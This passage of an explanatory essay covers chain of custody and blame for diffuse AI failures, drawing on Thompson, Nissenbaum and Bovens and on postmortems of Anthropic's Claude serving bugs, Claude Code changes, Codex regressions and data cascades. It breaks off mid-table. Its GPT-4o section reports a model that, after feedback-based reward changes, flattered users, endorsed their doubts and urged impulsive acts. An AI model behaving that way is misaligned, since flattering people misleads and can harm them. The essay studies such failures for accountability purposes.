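# Chain of custody for AI decisions and artifacts when no single actor is at fault

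## What a chain of custody is, and why many contributors can leave no one to blame

A chain of custody is a continuous record of who held an item, changed it and passed it on, kept so that others can check the item's history later. Police forces and forensic laboratories keep these records for evidence. In artificial intelligence, the items to track are artifacts, which are stored items that shape an AI system's behaviour or that the system produces, such as datasets, the numerical weights of a trained model, prompts, configurations and outputs. Decisions also need tracking, whether a person, a system or both made them.

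The record matters most after a diffuse failure, in which several contributions together cause harm, though none was malicious or sufficient on its own. A good record can help investigators find a thief, but after a diffuse failure there may be no culprit to find, and the people harmed will still want an explanation. How much the record can explain depends on what custody can prove and on how blame works when many people contributed to the outcome.

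### Custody of evidence

An officer who seizes a phone at a burglary gives it a number, writes down the place and time, and seals it in a bag. Everyone who takes the bag afterwards signs for it. The analyst who opens it notes what she did and seals it again. By the trial, the signatures should form an unbroken record from the house to the courtroom. The glossary entry *chain of custody*, from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), requires the name of each person who handled the evidence, the date and time of each collection or transfer, and the purpose of the transfer. NIST also lists the steps in order under the related term "chain of evidence": collection and identification, analysis, storage, preservation, presentation in court, and return to the owner.

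This paperwork shows only that the phone in court is the phone from the house, and that nobody had an unrecorded chance to tamper with it. It cannot show that the phone's owner broke into the house. If two days are missing from the record, nobody can rule out tampering during that time. The gap doesn't prove that anyone tampered with the phone, but it makes the phone weaker evidence.

The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, CISA (2023), extends the same definition from evidence to equipment, infrastructure, systems and data, and counts organisations as well as people among the handlers. Another edition of the guidance warns that when the chain is broken, outsiders can question the integrity of critical infrastructure operators' systems, and the operators may be unable to prove that the systems are intact. An AI company without records is in the same position, even if it did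 everything right.

### Where the idea strains

"Return to the owner" is the step that translates worst to AI models, because it assumes a single object that is in one place at a time. A model is a file that can be copied. When a company gives it to a customer, the company still has it, and anyone the customer forwards it to may have it too. Each copy is as genuine as the first, so there may be hundreds of correct answers to the question of who had the model in a given month.

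In an evidence room, a change to an item is contamination unless the record explains it, but AI developers change models on purpose. They fine-tune them (train them further on new data), compress them to run on cheaper machines, and give them new instructions. Each change produces a new artifact, so the record has to show what each artifact was made from as well as who has held it. Developers can also merge models, for instance by averaging the weights of several into one. The merged model has several parents, perhaps with different licences and different flaws, so its record looks more like a family tree than a chain. This recorded history of an artifact's origin and the steps that produced it is usually called provenance.

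Decisions are even harder to keep in custody, because a decision is an event. An automated loan refusal leaves no physical object to collect. Investigators can only hold records of it: the input, the model version, the settings, the output, and the name of whoever approved it. Unlike a phone left in a burgled house, these records exist only if someone arranged beforehand to save them.

A gap in the chain of custody causes the same problem for AI decisions as it does for other evidence. If a bank cannot establish which version of a model refused a loan, tests on the current version do not settle how the system behaved when it made the decision.

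### Many hands

Even a chain of custody with no gaps can leave it unclear whom to blame. Political theorists studied this problem in government before it arose in AI. Because many officials contribute in many ways to a modern state's decisions, it is hard to hold any one of them morally responsible. In *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials*, Dennis Thompson (1980) called this the problem of many hands. He argued that the two usual responses, blaming whoever is at the top and blaming everyone together, distort the notion of responsibility. He preferred to consider each person's responsibility separately.

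Thompson (2017), in *Designing Responsibility*, set out two tests for holding a person responsible. The causal test is whether the outcome would have happened but for what the person did or failed to do. The volitional test is whether the person could have done otherwise, or acted in ignorance or under compulsion. He thinks that applying these tests carefully shows more people to be responsible than organisations like to admit. If the excuse "if I hadn't done it, someone else would have" cleared one official, it would clear the next one too, until nobody was responsible. Thompson therefore counts an act as a cause if it would have been necessary for the outcome had no other sufficient act been present. Ignorance excuses little when it is negligent. To be responsible, an executive need not have foreseen which crew would skip which procedure, only that mistakes of that kind were likely.

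He also advises describing the outcome narrowly. On a strict test, perhaps no individual caused the environmental harm from the 2010 Gulf of Mexico oil spill, but it may be possible to name people who failed to take the usual safety precautions in drilling the well. This advice is useful for anyone designing records, since it favours entries about particular steps over general accounts of a project.

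These tests may not account for all of a harm, because being one cause among many does not make a person responsible for the whole. Thompson (2014), in *Responsibility for Failures of Government*, concedes that even after investigators have apportioned all the individual blame, the total can fall short of the harm. Others go further and argue that some harms leave a responsibility gap, where no person can fairly bear responsibility. Thompson proposes naming overseers in advance to watch how an organisation works and correct its defects, so that everyone knows whom to blame if they neglect the job. He admits the irony of adding more people to solve a problem caused by having too many involved.

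The standard example in computing is the Therac-25, a computer-controlled radiation machine that massively overdosed six patients over two years in the 1980s and contributed to the deaths of three. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* (2012) lists the contributing factors as software errors, inadequate testing, exaggerated claims of reliability, a bad interface, and poor follow-up on accident reports. One operator testified that she had grown used to the machine's cryptic error messages, most of which had nothing to do with patient safety. Nancy Leveson and Clark Turner, who analysed the accidents, found it hard to blame a single person, because no one's error or neglect would necessarily have been fatal without the others. Their detailed knowledge of the events gave them a longer list of contributors.

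### Four barriers, and what machine learning did to them

In 1996 the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum extended the problem from government to software and named four barriers to accountability: many hands, bugs, the computer as scapegoat, and ownership without liability. She later co-wrote a study of these barriers in machine learning, software whose behaviour comes from training on data. That study, *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (Cooper, Laufer and colleagues, 2022), finds that all four barriers remain and most have grown.

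In Nissenbaum's account, many hands contribute to software at several levels. No one in a company is in charge of every development decision, separate teams write separate modules, the finished program depends on other programs, and the hardware may be at fault instead of the code. Machine learning adds a pipeline in which one group frames the task and picks the data, another chooses the type of model, others train many candidates and select the one that scores best, and another monitors it in use. A bias in the dataset can grow during selection, so the fault belongs to no single stage. Developers also build on pre-trained models from other companies, which are themselves the work of many hands. The makers of these models design them for general use, and someone downstream then applies them to a specific task. If the makers never stated clearly what a model was for, they may share the blame.

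Nissenbaum worried that programmers excuse bugs as unavoidable. Cooper and colleagues grant that this excuse has become more plausible, because statistical systems will make mistakes and a model with a perfect score is usually suspect. They imagine a skin-cancer detector with an expected accuracy of 94 per cent. As long as it meets that figure, its developers can describe every missed tumour as an expected error. If its accuracy then drops substantially, they can blame a bug. In either case, nobody has to discuss whether the training data were poor or who decided that 94 per cent was good enough.

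Nissenbaum compared blaming a computer to blaming the bullet in a shooting. The bullet played a causal part but had no intent. With machine learning, people can also blame chance. Training the same architecture twice on the same data, changing only the order of the examples, can produce models that behave differently. Someone can then attribute a missed tumour to randomness, even though people chose the training procedure and released the resulting model.

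The last barrier is ownership without liability, in which companies claim strong property rights in software but use the terms of service to disclaim responsibility for the harm it does. AI providers now also cite trade secrecy to refuse independent auditors, and manufacturers shift blame to the human user, as happened after accidents with Tesla's Autopilot. This is the most awkward of the four barriers for custody, because the company that holds the records may have the most reason to withhold them.

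Better records would help with the problem of many hands and make it harder to pass off a deliberate choice as a bug or chance, but they would not change a contract that excludes liability. Cooper and colleagues call tracing harms through pre-trained components an "addressable technical challenge", though they argue this without testing it. Their claim also covers only tracing, and a fully traced harm can still have a dozen contributors.

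The same pattern appears in *TASRA* (Andrew Critch and Stuart Russell, 2023), which sorts societal-scale risks from AI by who is accountable for them. One category is harm from AI built by a diffuse collection of creators, where no one is uniquely accountable for the technology's creation or use. The paper compares this to a tragedy of the commons. When the Therac-25 harmed six people in a handful of clinics, investigators could at least list the parties involved. Even that may not be possible when the harm affects a whole society.

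### Answering to someone

People use "accountability" loosely, often to mean openness or good conduct in general. In *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), the political scientist Mark Bovens defined it more strictly as a relationship between an actor and a forum, such as a court, regulator, parliament, professional body or journalist. The actor has an obligation to explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. The consequences can be informal, and the forum need not impose any, but they must be possible.

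Under this definition, a company that publishes its logs is transparent but may not be accountable to anyone. No particular forum has to read the logs, and there may be no forum with the power to question the company about them. A record gives a forum something to work with but cannot replace it.

Bovens also describes how forums cope with many hands. They can hold the organisation liable as a body, without searching for individuals. They can call the person at the top to account and leave the rest to internal discipline. They can make any member answer for the whole group, which he thinks fair only in special cases, such as a small cabinet. Or they can judge each person on his or her own contribution, which is the fairest course but the hardest to carry out. The choice affects how detailed a record must be. Corporate liability may require little more than proof that the harm came from the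 organisation, while judging individuals requires a record of who did what. Bovens was writing about public bodies, each with its own chain of command. An AI system usually passes through several companies, so no one person is in charge of everyone involved.

### What happened, what caused it, who must answer

A forum has several tasks, which need different evidence. *Introduction: An Interactionist View of Accountability* quotes the political scientist Johan Olsen, who lists establishing facts, assigning causality and responsibility, applying standards to conduct, and sanctioning what falls short. It helps anyone who keeps or judges records to separate three questions.

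- **What happened?** This asks for a sequence of events: which data, which model, which output, who approved it and when. A record can answer it directly.
- **What caused it?** This asks about events that did not take place. One party's causal contribution is how much less likely the harm would have been without that party's part in it, and no log lists the alternatives.
- **Who must answer?** This depends on duties, on what people knew or should have known, and on which forum is asking.

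Investigators can establish what happened in detail without saying who was to blame. The commission on the attacks of 11 September 2001 published a gripping 567-page report that deliberately assigned no individual blame. One of its chairs later explained that listing bad actors would have broken up the commission. Thompson thinks the choice also damaged the recommendations. The report states that "information was not shared" without identifying who failed to share it, so a reader cannot tell which office to redesign. Records that omit who acted have the same defect.

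An invented case shows how much the questions can differ. A housing association uses an AI system to rank repair requests by urgency. The association is the deployer, which means it uses the system in its own work. The provider is the company that developed the system and put it on the market. A tenant writes that her boiler's flame has turned yellow. The system ranks the request as routine, a clerk approves the ranking along with 300 others, and the visit is scheduled for ten days later. On the sixth day, carbon monoxide puts the tenant in hospital.

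The records are complete and nobody disputes them. The provider trained the model on old repair tickets, in which gas faults rarely appear as urgent because tenants used to report them by phone. The provider stated in its documentation that it never tested the model on gas faults. In the spring, the association closed the phone line. A month later, it lengthened the routine wait from four days to ten because it was short of fitters.

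So everyone knows what happened, but the cause is less clear. Under the old four-day wait, a fitter would have come in time, but he would still have had to spot the fault. The tenant might have called if the phone line had been open, but the logs can't show whether she would have. The model might have ranked her request as urgent if its training data had included the phoned-in complaints, and the way to find out is to retrain it with them and test it on her request.

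Investigators might do all that and conclude that any one of these changes would have kept her out of hospital. They would still have to decide whether the provider had a duty to test for gas faults or did enough by disclosing that it had not, whether the association should have read that disclosure before it closed its phones, and whether anyone can expect a clerk to catch one bad ranking in 300. A court hearing the tenant's claim and a manager reviewing the clerk's work could agree on every entry in the log and still answer these questions differently.

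## How a failure becomes impossible to trace without anyone hiding anything

In the housing association's case, everyone agreed on what had happened and argued only about what followed from it. Engineers investigating a real AI failure may spend weeks without establishing what happened. They can fail to identify which change caused it even when they built the system, have its logs and want to fix it.

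In *How the Machine "Thinks"* (2016), Jenna Burrell distinguished three reasons why people cannot see how an algorithm reaches its results. A company or state may keep the algorithm secret. Most people cannot read code, so publishing it would not help them. And a trained model may weigh so many variables together that even an expert cannot follow its workings. These reasons don't fully explain the failures that the AI companies Anthropic and OpenAI have described since 2025. The companies' own engineers investigated and could read the code, and Anthropic's engineers found the faults in the software around the model. But the investigators lacked a link between a user's complaint and the change that had caused it.

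### Three faults in one month

Anthropic runs its Claude models on three kinds of chip and sells access to them directly and through Amazon's and Google's cloud services. In August 2025, users began to complain that Claude's answers had got worse, especially when it wrote code. The Decoder's *Anthropic confirms technical bugs after weeks of complaints* (2025) describes both general complaints and detailed bug reports. Anthropic could not at first distinguish these from the usual negative feedback, and it opened an investigation only in late August.

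Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) traced the decline to three separate faults in the software that serves the models.

| Fault | Models and dates | What users could notice |
|---|---|---|
| Routing error: some requests went to the wrong servers | Sonnet 4, from 5 August; Anthropic began deploying the fix on 4 September | Worse answers, often several in a row |
| Output corruption: a wrong setting on some servers | Opus 4.1 and Opus 4, 25–28 August; Sonnet 4, 25 August to 2 September | Thai or Chinese characters in English answers, obvious errors in code |
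| Compiler fault: the likeliest next word sometimes dropped out | Haiku 3.5, late August to 4 September; apparently Opus 3, until 12 September; possibly Sonnet 4 | A prompt that worked once and failed the next time |

Someone using Sonnet 4 in the last week of August could encounter two of these faults, and perhaps all three. Someone using Opus 4.1 could encounter only the corrupted output, for about three days. Customers who used Claude through Amazon were exposed only to the routing error, which affected 0.18 per cent of Sonnet 4 requests there at its peak. Users' reports would therefore contradict one another even if each was accurate. No single explanation would fit most of the reports, so the decline looked random.

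### A routine change and an old fault

The routing error began while Anthropic was preparing servers for a new version of Sonnet 4 that could take in up to a million tokens (words or parts of words) at once. From 5 August, some ordinary short requests, about 0.8 per cent of all Sonnet 4 requests, went to those servers by mistake. Nobody at the company noticed for more than three weeks.

On 29 August, staff made a routine change to the load balancing, which spreads requests across servers. The change unintentionally sent many more short requests to the long-context servers. In the worst hour, on 31 August, 16 per cent of Sonnet 4 requests went to the wrong servers, twenty times the original share. Complaints jumped on the day of the change, but Anthropic did not immediately connect them to it.

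Anyone who asked what had changed on 29 August would have found a maintenance job with nothing wrong in it. The faulty change had been made 24 days earlier, with no comparable jump in complaints. An investigator needed to know both dates and that the two changes acted on the same traffic. Dividing the harm between the changes is a problem of joint causes, which arises only after someone has found both.

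The routing was also "sticky", meaning that a server that had answered a user would probably get that user's follow-up requests too. About 30 per cent of people who used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, in this period had at least one message sent to the wrong kind of server. Because of the sticky routing, some of them got a run of bad answers while colleagues saw nothing unusual.

### The workaround that hid a deeper fault

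The compiler fault had a longer history. To choose the next token, Claude calculates a probability for every candidate, discards the unlikely ones and picks at random from the rest. Because the models are too large for one chip, many chips have to combine their results to sort the candidates.

In December 2024, Anthropic's engineers noticed that on TPUs, Google's AI chips, the most likely token was occasionally missing from the list of candidates when the temperature was zero. At that setting, the model should always choose the most likely token. The engineers added a workaround for that case.

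By August 2025, they had found a cause. The models calculated probabilities as 16-bit numbers, but the compiler, which translates code into instructions for the chip, could convert some operations to more precise 32-bit numbers because the chip handled those faster. Two operations that should have identified the same token as most likely therefore ran at different precision. When their results differed, the most likely token could be excluded from the options altogether.

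In late August, the engineers deployed new code that removed this mismatch. At the same time, they took out the December workaround because they believed they had fixed the underlying problem. But the workaround had also been masking a fault in another operation, approximate top-k, a shortcut for quickly finding the most likely tokens. The shortcut should make mistakes only among the least likely tokens, where they hardly matter. For certain batch sizes (the number of requests processed together) and model configurations, though, it returned completely wrong results and could drop the most likely token.

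The fault was also hard to observe. It came and went depending on which operations ran before or after it, and even on whether the engineers had turned on their debugging tools. The same code gave correct results on ordinary processors. Anthropic eventually replaced the shortcut with an exact calculation, which turned out to slow things down much less than it once had. It never reproduced the fault on Sonnet 4 but reversed the change there too, as a precaution. It is still unknown whether the fault affected Sonnet 4 users.

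Better notes on the workaround would have had limited value. They would have correctly explained why someone added it, but not its other effect, which nobody knew about. A record of when someone removed the workaround, and on which models, would have been more useful to an investigator. Even that date is uncertain in public, because the postmortem gives 25 August for the new code in one passage and 26 August in another. The corrupted output began on 25 August, so a day's difference could lead someone to blame the wrong change.

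### How much a noisy test can miss

Before releasing a change, Anthropic ran benchmarks and safety evaluations, had engineers try the system by hand, and deployed to a small group first. These checks missed the decline users were reporting, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake and still reaches an acceptable answer. The company concluded it had relied too heavily on noisy evaluations.

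This example shows how large a problem noise can be, though all its figures are assumed except the two shares of misrouted requests. Suppose that human graders accept 90 per cent of normal answers and 60 per cent of degraded ones. Some of the normal answers they reject will reflect ordinary variation between identical runs. If 0.8 per cent of requests are degraded, overall acceptance falls from 90 per cent to 89.76 per cent, and if 16 per cent are degraded, it falls to 85.2 per cent.

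The graders compare a group of answers from before a change with an equally large group from after it. They accept a 5 per cent risk of a false alarm and want an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real drop. A standard approximation gives the number of answers they need in each group:

n ≈ 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the acceptance rates in the two groups, and 7.85 follows from the chosen 5 and 80 per cent.

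| Comparison | Acceptance rates | Graded answers needed per group |
|---|---|---|
| Before and after, 0.8% of requests affected | 90% and 89.76% | about 250,000 |
| Before and after, 16% affected | 90% and 85.2% | about 740 |
| Correct servers and wrong servers | 90% and 60% | about 29 |

The number of answers that must be graded grows with the inverse square of the difference between the two rates, so even a small dilution of the fault means grading many more. When only 0.8 per cent of requests are misrouted, people would have to grade half a million answers, and no company is going to do that to check one routine change. But if the log names the pool of servers that handled each request, graders can compare the two pools using only 29 answers from each. The company would have to log about 3,600 requests to find 29 misrouted ones, but logging takes little work, and the graders would read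 only 58 answers.

One extra field in the log makes that difference, though somebody still has to think of comparing the pools. An investigator who tests twenty logged fields should expect about one false alarm. Tightening the threshold to allow for this raises the requirement to about 55 answers per pool, which is still manageable. Sticky routing, which keeps sending the same user to the same pool, is a bigger problem because the formula treats answers as independent. If 29 answers come from one user in one afternoon, they are much weaker evidence than 29 from different people.

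### Failing cases that engineers could not read

Anthropic limits how and when its engineers can open users' conversations, particularly those that users have not submitted as feedback. These limits kept the engineers from examining the conversations in which Claude had failed, which they needed to identify and reproduce the faults.

The privacy rule protected users by keeping the owner's own staff from seeing their conversations, so it doesn't fit easily into Burrell's category of secrecy, in which an owner keeps outsiders from seeing its system. Dropping the rule would be a poor remedy, given what people confide to chatbots. Engineers can get some of the same information without opening anyone's conversation by sending identical test prompts to every pool of servers and grading the answers. After the incident, Anthropic promised something close to this, saying it would run its quality evaluations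 continuously on the live systems. It also promised better tools for investigating users' reports while preserving their privacy.

In April 2026, during a later round of complaints about Claude Code, a user supplied the identifiers of five conversations, and Boris Cherny of the Claude Code team, who posts as bcherny, read all five. Within hours, he confirmed from the logs that every request had been set to high reasoning effort, which ruled out a recent reduction in the default effort as the cause. He also saw that the model had done no reasoning at all on the turns where it invented facts. He suspected the feature that lets the model decide how long to think, but five transcripts were not enough to establish the cause. Users who switched the feature off disagreed about whether it helped, and Anthropic did not include it among the causes it announced later that month.

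From the published facts, "no one at fault" seems fair to the individuals in the 2025 case. Whoever removed the workaround had a sound reason, whoever adjusted the load balancing was doing routine work, and part of the trouble came from a compiler that was not Anthropic's own. The phrase is less fair as a description of the company. Anthropic chose the tests and admits it should have found their gaps earlier. It also had no clear way to connect complaints with its own recent changes, and the organisation has to build one because no single engineer sees all the changes.

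### Claude Code in the spring of 2026

Seven months later, on 23 April 2026, Anthropic published another explanation, *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*. It traced about six weeks of complaints to three changes in the product built around the model.

- **Reasoning effort.** On 4 March, Anthropic lowered the default from high to medium, because at high effort the model sometimes thought for so long that the screen appeared frozen. It reversed the change on 7 April.
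- **Old reasoning.** On 26 March, it released a change that should have cleared the model's earlier reasoning once, when a user returned to a session after more than an hour. A bug cleared it again on every later turn, so Claude kept working while losing track of why it had done things. Anthropic fixed the bug on 10 April.
- **Length limits.** On 16 April, it instructed the model to keep text between tool calls to 25 words and final answers to 100 unless the task needed more. It removed the instruction on 20 April, after one of a broader set of tests showed a 3 per cent drop in performance.

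As in 2025, the changes affected different users at different times. The bug in clearing old reasoning also produced two seemingly unrelated complaints: some users found Claude forgetful and repetitive, while others used up their allowance too quickly. Anthropic believes the bug explains both, because the altered requests also no longer matched the stored text that makes repeated requests cheaper.

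Two unrelated experiments then made the cause harder to find. One, on message queues, ran only on Anthropic's internal systems. The other changed how the product displayed the model's reasoning and happened to suppress the bug in most command-line sessions, so staff missed it even when they tested the public version. The faulty code had already passed human and automated reviews, several kinds of automated tests and everyday use by employees. Finding the cause took more than a week.

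Afterwards, Anthropic asked two of its models to review the faulty code. Opus 4.7 found the bug when given all the relevant code repositories, but Opus 4.6 did not. The bug lay where three parts of the system met, so a reviewer who saw only one part was unlikely to spot it. Similarly, complete records of each component can still leave out how the components behaved together.

#### When the record changes along with the system

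Some users investigated for themselves. LeadDev's *How Anthropic's silence fueled a Claude Code trust crisis* (2026) attributes the best-known analysis to Stella Laurenzo, a senior director of AI at the chip company AMD. The analysis covered 6,852 session files and found that Claude had moved from reading files before acting to editing them straight away. benvanik (2026) posted a version with the same counts, *Extended Thinking Is Load-Bearing for Senior Engineering Workflows*, which notes that most of the logs for January were gone. Claude had worked well that month, so the analysis had only summaries for its baseline. In a Hacker News discussion, *Issue: Claude Code is unusable for complex engineering tasks with Feb updates* (2026), the person who claimed authorship of the report said that Claude Code deletes local logs after 20 days by default. Many users therefore had no earlier logs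 left to compare by the time they suspected a decline.

Cherny raised a different objection in the same discussion. When a setting introduced in February was on, the product didn't display the model's reasoning or keep the raw reasoning in the transcripts on users' machines. Anyone who counted reasoning in those files would see a sharp fall even if the model was thinking as much as before. Cherny agreed that two other changes, including the lower default effort, could have reduced how much the model thought. But no one could tell from the files alone how much of a fall came from the model thinking less and how much from the change in what the product saved.

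Another participant pointed to a public tracker of Claude Code's performance that showed no problem. That is weak evidence against a fault unless the tracker's sample was very large. Under the assumptions of the grading example, a tracker that graded 50 answers a day would need about two weeks of results on each side of a change to detect a fault in 16 per cent of requests, and more than 13 years on each side to detect one in 0.8 per cent.

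#### Seven weeks

Many users were angrier about the wait than about the faults. Nolan (2026, *Anthropic says engineering missteps were behind Claude Code's monthlong decline*, Fortune) reported that some felt "gaslit" because the company had at first implied that nothing was wrong and that users were largely to blame. LeadDev described Anthropic as largely silent for weeks and counted about seven weeks between the first change and the full explanation. An engineering executive told LeadDev that developers most want to hear that someone is investigating, even before anyone knows the cause.

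On 6 April, Cherny publicly defended the lower effort setting and said a notice in the product had told users about it. But the bug that cleared old reasoning was still active that day, so users who took his advice and raised the effort setting could still have had trouble. Anthropic told Fortune that it had fully documented the technical causes.

By then some users had instead concluded that Anthropic was short of computing power and had quietly reduced quality to save it. The company says it never intentionally degrades its models. Users had no records to test either claim, and they couldn't easily confirm the repairs. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* mentions a user who reported that the length instructions were still in the system prompt after Anthropic said it had removed them.

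Anthropic bears some fault for the change in reasoning effort. Its own tests had shown slightly lower intelligence at medium effort, and it chose to accept that for the sake of speed, which it later called the wrong tradeoff. The bug in clearing old reasoning is closer to an honest accident, since it got past every check that a careful team would normally run.

Even so, Anthropic had less excuse the second time. It had promised more sensitive evaluations in September 2025, yet in March 2026 its evaluations again failed at first to reproduce what users were describing. The promised work may have succeeded in the serving infrastructure, where the earlier faults were, since Anthropic could rule that layer out immediately this time. But it already knew that users could notice a decline that its tests missed, so by Thompson's standard, not foreseeing this particular bug is a weak excuse.

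### Changes that looked good separately

In April 2025, an OpenAI update made GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, noticeably sycophantic. It flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the rollout finished on Friday 25 April, the problem was clear by Sunday, and the company began restoring the previous version on Monday.

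OpenAI often tests many small adjustments to training separately, then combines them in one model and evaluates that model before launch. This update included changes to make better use of user feedback, memory and more recent data, each of which had looked beneficial alone.

The trouble seems to have come from how the changes combined. In reinforcement learning, the model writes answers, a set of reward signals scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The update added a reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT, and people tend to approve of answers that agree with them. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. It called this an early assessment and said only that each change "may have played a part". It had seen the memory feature make sycophancy worse in some cases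 but had no evidence that it did so broadly.

Testing every combination of changes quickly becomes impractical. Ten changes form 45 pairs, and they can be included or left out in 1,024 ways. But OpenAI could have caught this problem without testing every combination, because it evaluated the finished model before launch. That evaluation included no test for sycophancy, although OpenAI's published guidelines for model behaviour discouraged it and staff had been discussing the risk for some time. The standard evaluations looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Since the complaint was that the model pleased people too much, those users' approval was poor evidence that it was safe to release.

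Some of OpenAI's expert testers said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. The company weighed their impressions against the good scores and launched anyway, which it now calls "the wrong call". "No one at fault" is harder to defend here than in the other two cases because the company overrode a warning, even though the people who designed each adjustment may have done nothing wrong.

OpenAI's account of that decision uses "we" throughout. Readers learn that testers had doubts, but not who heard them, who approved the launch or what reasons they gave at the time. To judge the decision fairly, a forum would need a record of the objection and the answer to it. Test scores are recorded automatically, but someone has to choose to write down a tester's unease. OpenAI has since said it will formally treat behaviour problems as grounds for blocking a launch, even when the evidence is only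 qualitative.

### Explanations that end the search too early

In both 2025 cases, the first official explanation named too few causes. In its initial notice, quoted by the software developer Simon Willison in *Claude Opus 4.1 and Opus 4 degraded quality*, Anthropic blamed a single software rollout that had affected Opus 4.1 for 56.5 hours. On 9 September, Anthropic listed two further bugs on its status page, *Model output quality* (2025), and described both as resolved. Three days later, it added that one of them had also affected Opus 3. The full account of three overlapping faults followed on 17 September. In its first statement on GPT-4o, which Willison called relatively thin in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback. Within days, it described several changes that might have worked together.

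A correct first explanation can keep engineers from finding other faults. After they repair a real fault, complaints fall, and they may be tempted to treat the remaining ones as noise. If the provider keeps its early diagnoses on file with their dates, others can at least see which complaints came in after the supposed repair.

Investigators can also make the opposite mistake and settle for many small causes when they could still find a specific one. In October 2025, OpenAI investigated reports that Codex, its programming tool, was getting worse. Tibo (2025) reported in *Ghosts in the Codex Machine* that the team had found no single large problem and believed the cause was a combination of shifting behaviour and smaller faults.

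An outside developer, John Zachary Fitch, later described a fault that had entered Codex in a release on 1 October and was still there after this investigation. A security measure had removed settings that tell programs where to find their software libraries. Programs that Codex ran often loaded different libraries instead of giving a clear error, and performance collapsed. Fitch reported the cause on 8 January 2026, with benchmarks and a way to reproduce it, and a fix was in the code the next day.

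His account doesn't show that this fault explained all the complaints about Codex, and OpenAI's broader diagnosis may have been correct but incomplete. But it took 14 weeks to find a defect that could be fixed in a day, in a tool whose developers had just spent time looking for defects. When investigators conclude that a failure had many small causes and no single culprit, they may be right, or they may not have finished searching. Outsiders can tell which only if the investigators publish what they checked and ruled out.

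### Faults that take years to appear

In all these cases, the engineers could at least look through recent software releases. When the fault is in the data, the decision that caused it may be years old and may have been made by another organisation. *Everyone wants to do the model work, not the data work* (Sambasivan, Kapania and colleagues, 2021) documented this before large language models were in wide use. It draws on interviews with 53 people in India, the United States, and East and West Africa who were building AI for areas such as health, farming, lending and conservation.

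The researchers used the term "data cascade" for a data problem that compounds through later stages and causes harm at the end. In their interviews, 92 per cent of participants had experienced at least one, and 45.3 per cent had experienced two or more in a single project. These figures are self-reported by a small sample recruited partly through personal contacts, so they are not estimates for the whole industry. The study's description of how cascades stay hidden is more useful than its figures.

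One team trained a system to predict where poachers would strike, and patrollers disputed its predictions. Most poaching attacks turned out to be missing from the data. Models trained on clean images to detect eye disease failed on images with small specks of dust. If the weather shifted a traffic camera slightly, a system could stop recognising violations. In each case, the people who collected the data or trained the model may have done competent work.

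Teams usually measured the accuracy of the whole system, which can show that something is wrong but not which dataset is responsible. Cascades that began with changes in the physical world took the longest to appear, up to two or three years, and almost always did so after the system was in use. By then, the people who had made the original choices might have moved to other work.

Sambasivan and colleagues found that most cascades were avoidable, and they blamed incentives more than carelessness. Practitioners earned publications and promotion for building models but got little recognition for looking after data, which clients were reluctant to pay for. That puts the fault with the organisations that set the priorities, and partly with the field as a whole. About a fifth of interviewees had suffered a cascade because documentation was missing when data passed between organisations. Some had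 to discard part or all of a dataset because nobody could tell what it contained. They had usually found the problem by chance, while checking individual examples by hand.

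## Deciding what to record, and for how long

The teams that threw away datasets learned which notes they needed only after the data had failed. Anyone who sets up records earlier has to guess what will go wrong. A practical way to do this is to list the questions an investigator will ask, then choose the fields that would answer them. Most of the questions come from the failures described so far.

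| Question | Fields that answer it | Where it mattered |
|---|---|---|
| Which system produced this output? | Time, model version, software version, group of servers | Misrouted Sonnet 4 requests |
| What was the system given? | Input, instructions, settings, any documents it looked up | Lower reasoning effort in Claude Code |
| What had changed, and when? | Start and end of each change, systems affected, reason | The workaround Anthropic removed in August 2025 |
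| Who decided, and what did they know? | Name or role, reasons, evidence, objections | The GPT-4o update |
| What did people do with the output? | Reviewer, and whether they accepted, edited or rejected it | The clerk who approved 300 repair rankings |
| What was the log saving at the time? | Logging settings and changes to them | Reasoning missing from Claude Code's session files |

The last row is easy to forget, because people tend to treat the log as a fixed instrument.

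A proposed field can be tested by asking whether an investigator would do anything differently if its value were different. The group of servers passes this test, while the colour scheme of a chat window almost certainly fails. The test can't identify every useful field in advance, so it makes sense to record identifiers generously, since they take only a few bytes and usually reveal little about a customer, and to be much stricter about recording the text of conversations.

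### From pretraining to complaints

*Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) applies the same thinking to a model's whole lifecycle. It proposes an audit trail, a time-ordered record of events and human decisions, built so that others can detect later changes to the record.

The records start with pretraining, the first and largest round of training. The developer records where each part of the data came from, how it collected and filtered that data, what the licences allow, and which dataset version went into which training run. A company that later adopts the model records the exact version, where it obtained it, its intended uses, and which of the provider's documents it relied on. In the boiler case, the record of those documents would help show whether the housing association had the provider's warning about gas faults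 when it chose the system.

In the next stage, adaptation, some companies fine-tune the model, while others change only its prompts, tools or the documents it can search. Ojewale and colleagues want version numbers on all of these, so that every change to a prompt has a date and an author. They also want evaluation results stored with their scope, so a later reviewer can see what nobody tested.

At deployment, the record includes where and when the approved version ran, its settings, and who could change it or restore an earlier version. It also notes whether the system was on trial with a few users or open to everyone. Monitoring results, complaints and repairs are added later, along with the name of whoever handled each complaint, the evidence they consulted and what they decided. The record also includes the company's logging and retention policy.

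Engineering tools already log much of the technical side. The framework mainly adds human decisions to the same sequence, as three types of event. An approval authorises something, such as a launch or the use of a dataset. A risk waiver permits a departure from a standard control, for a limited time or purpose. An attestation is a statement by a named party, for example that an evaluation was complete. Each event records the person responsible, their reasons, any conditions, and references to supporting documents.

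The three types leave out objections. The testers who thought GPT-4o felt slightly off had nothing to approve, waive or attest, so a trail with only these types could record the approval without their doubts. Adding a fourth type would be a simple fix. Any tester could file an objection, and whoever approved the launch would have to answer it in writing.

### The fields of one event

All events in the framework share a small core of fields. The example values here are invented and describe a bank changing its mortgage assistant's instructions.

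| Field | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
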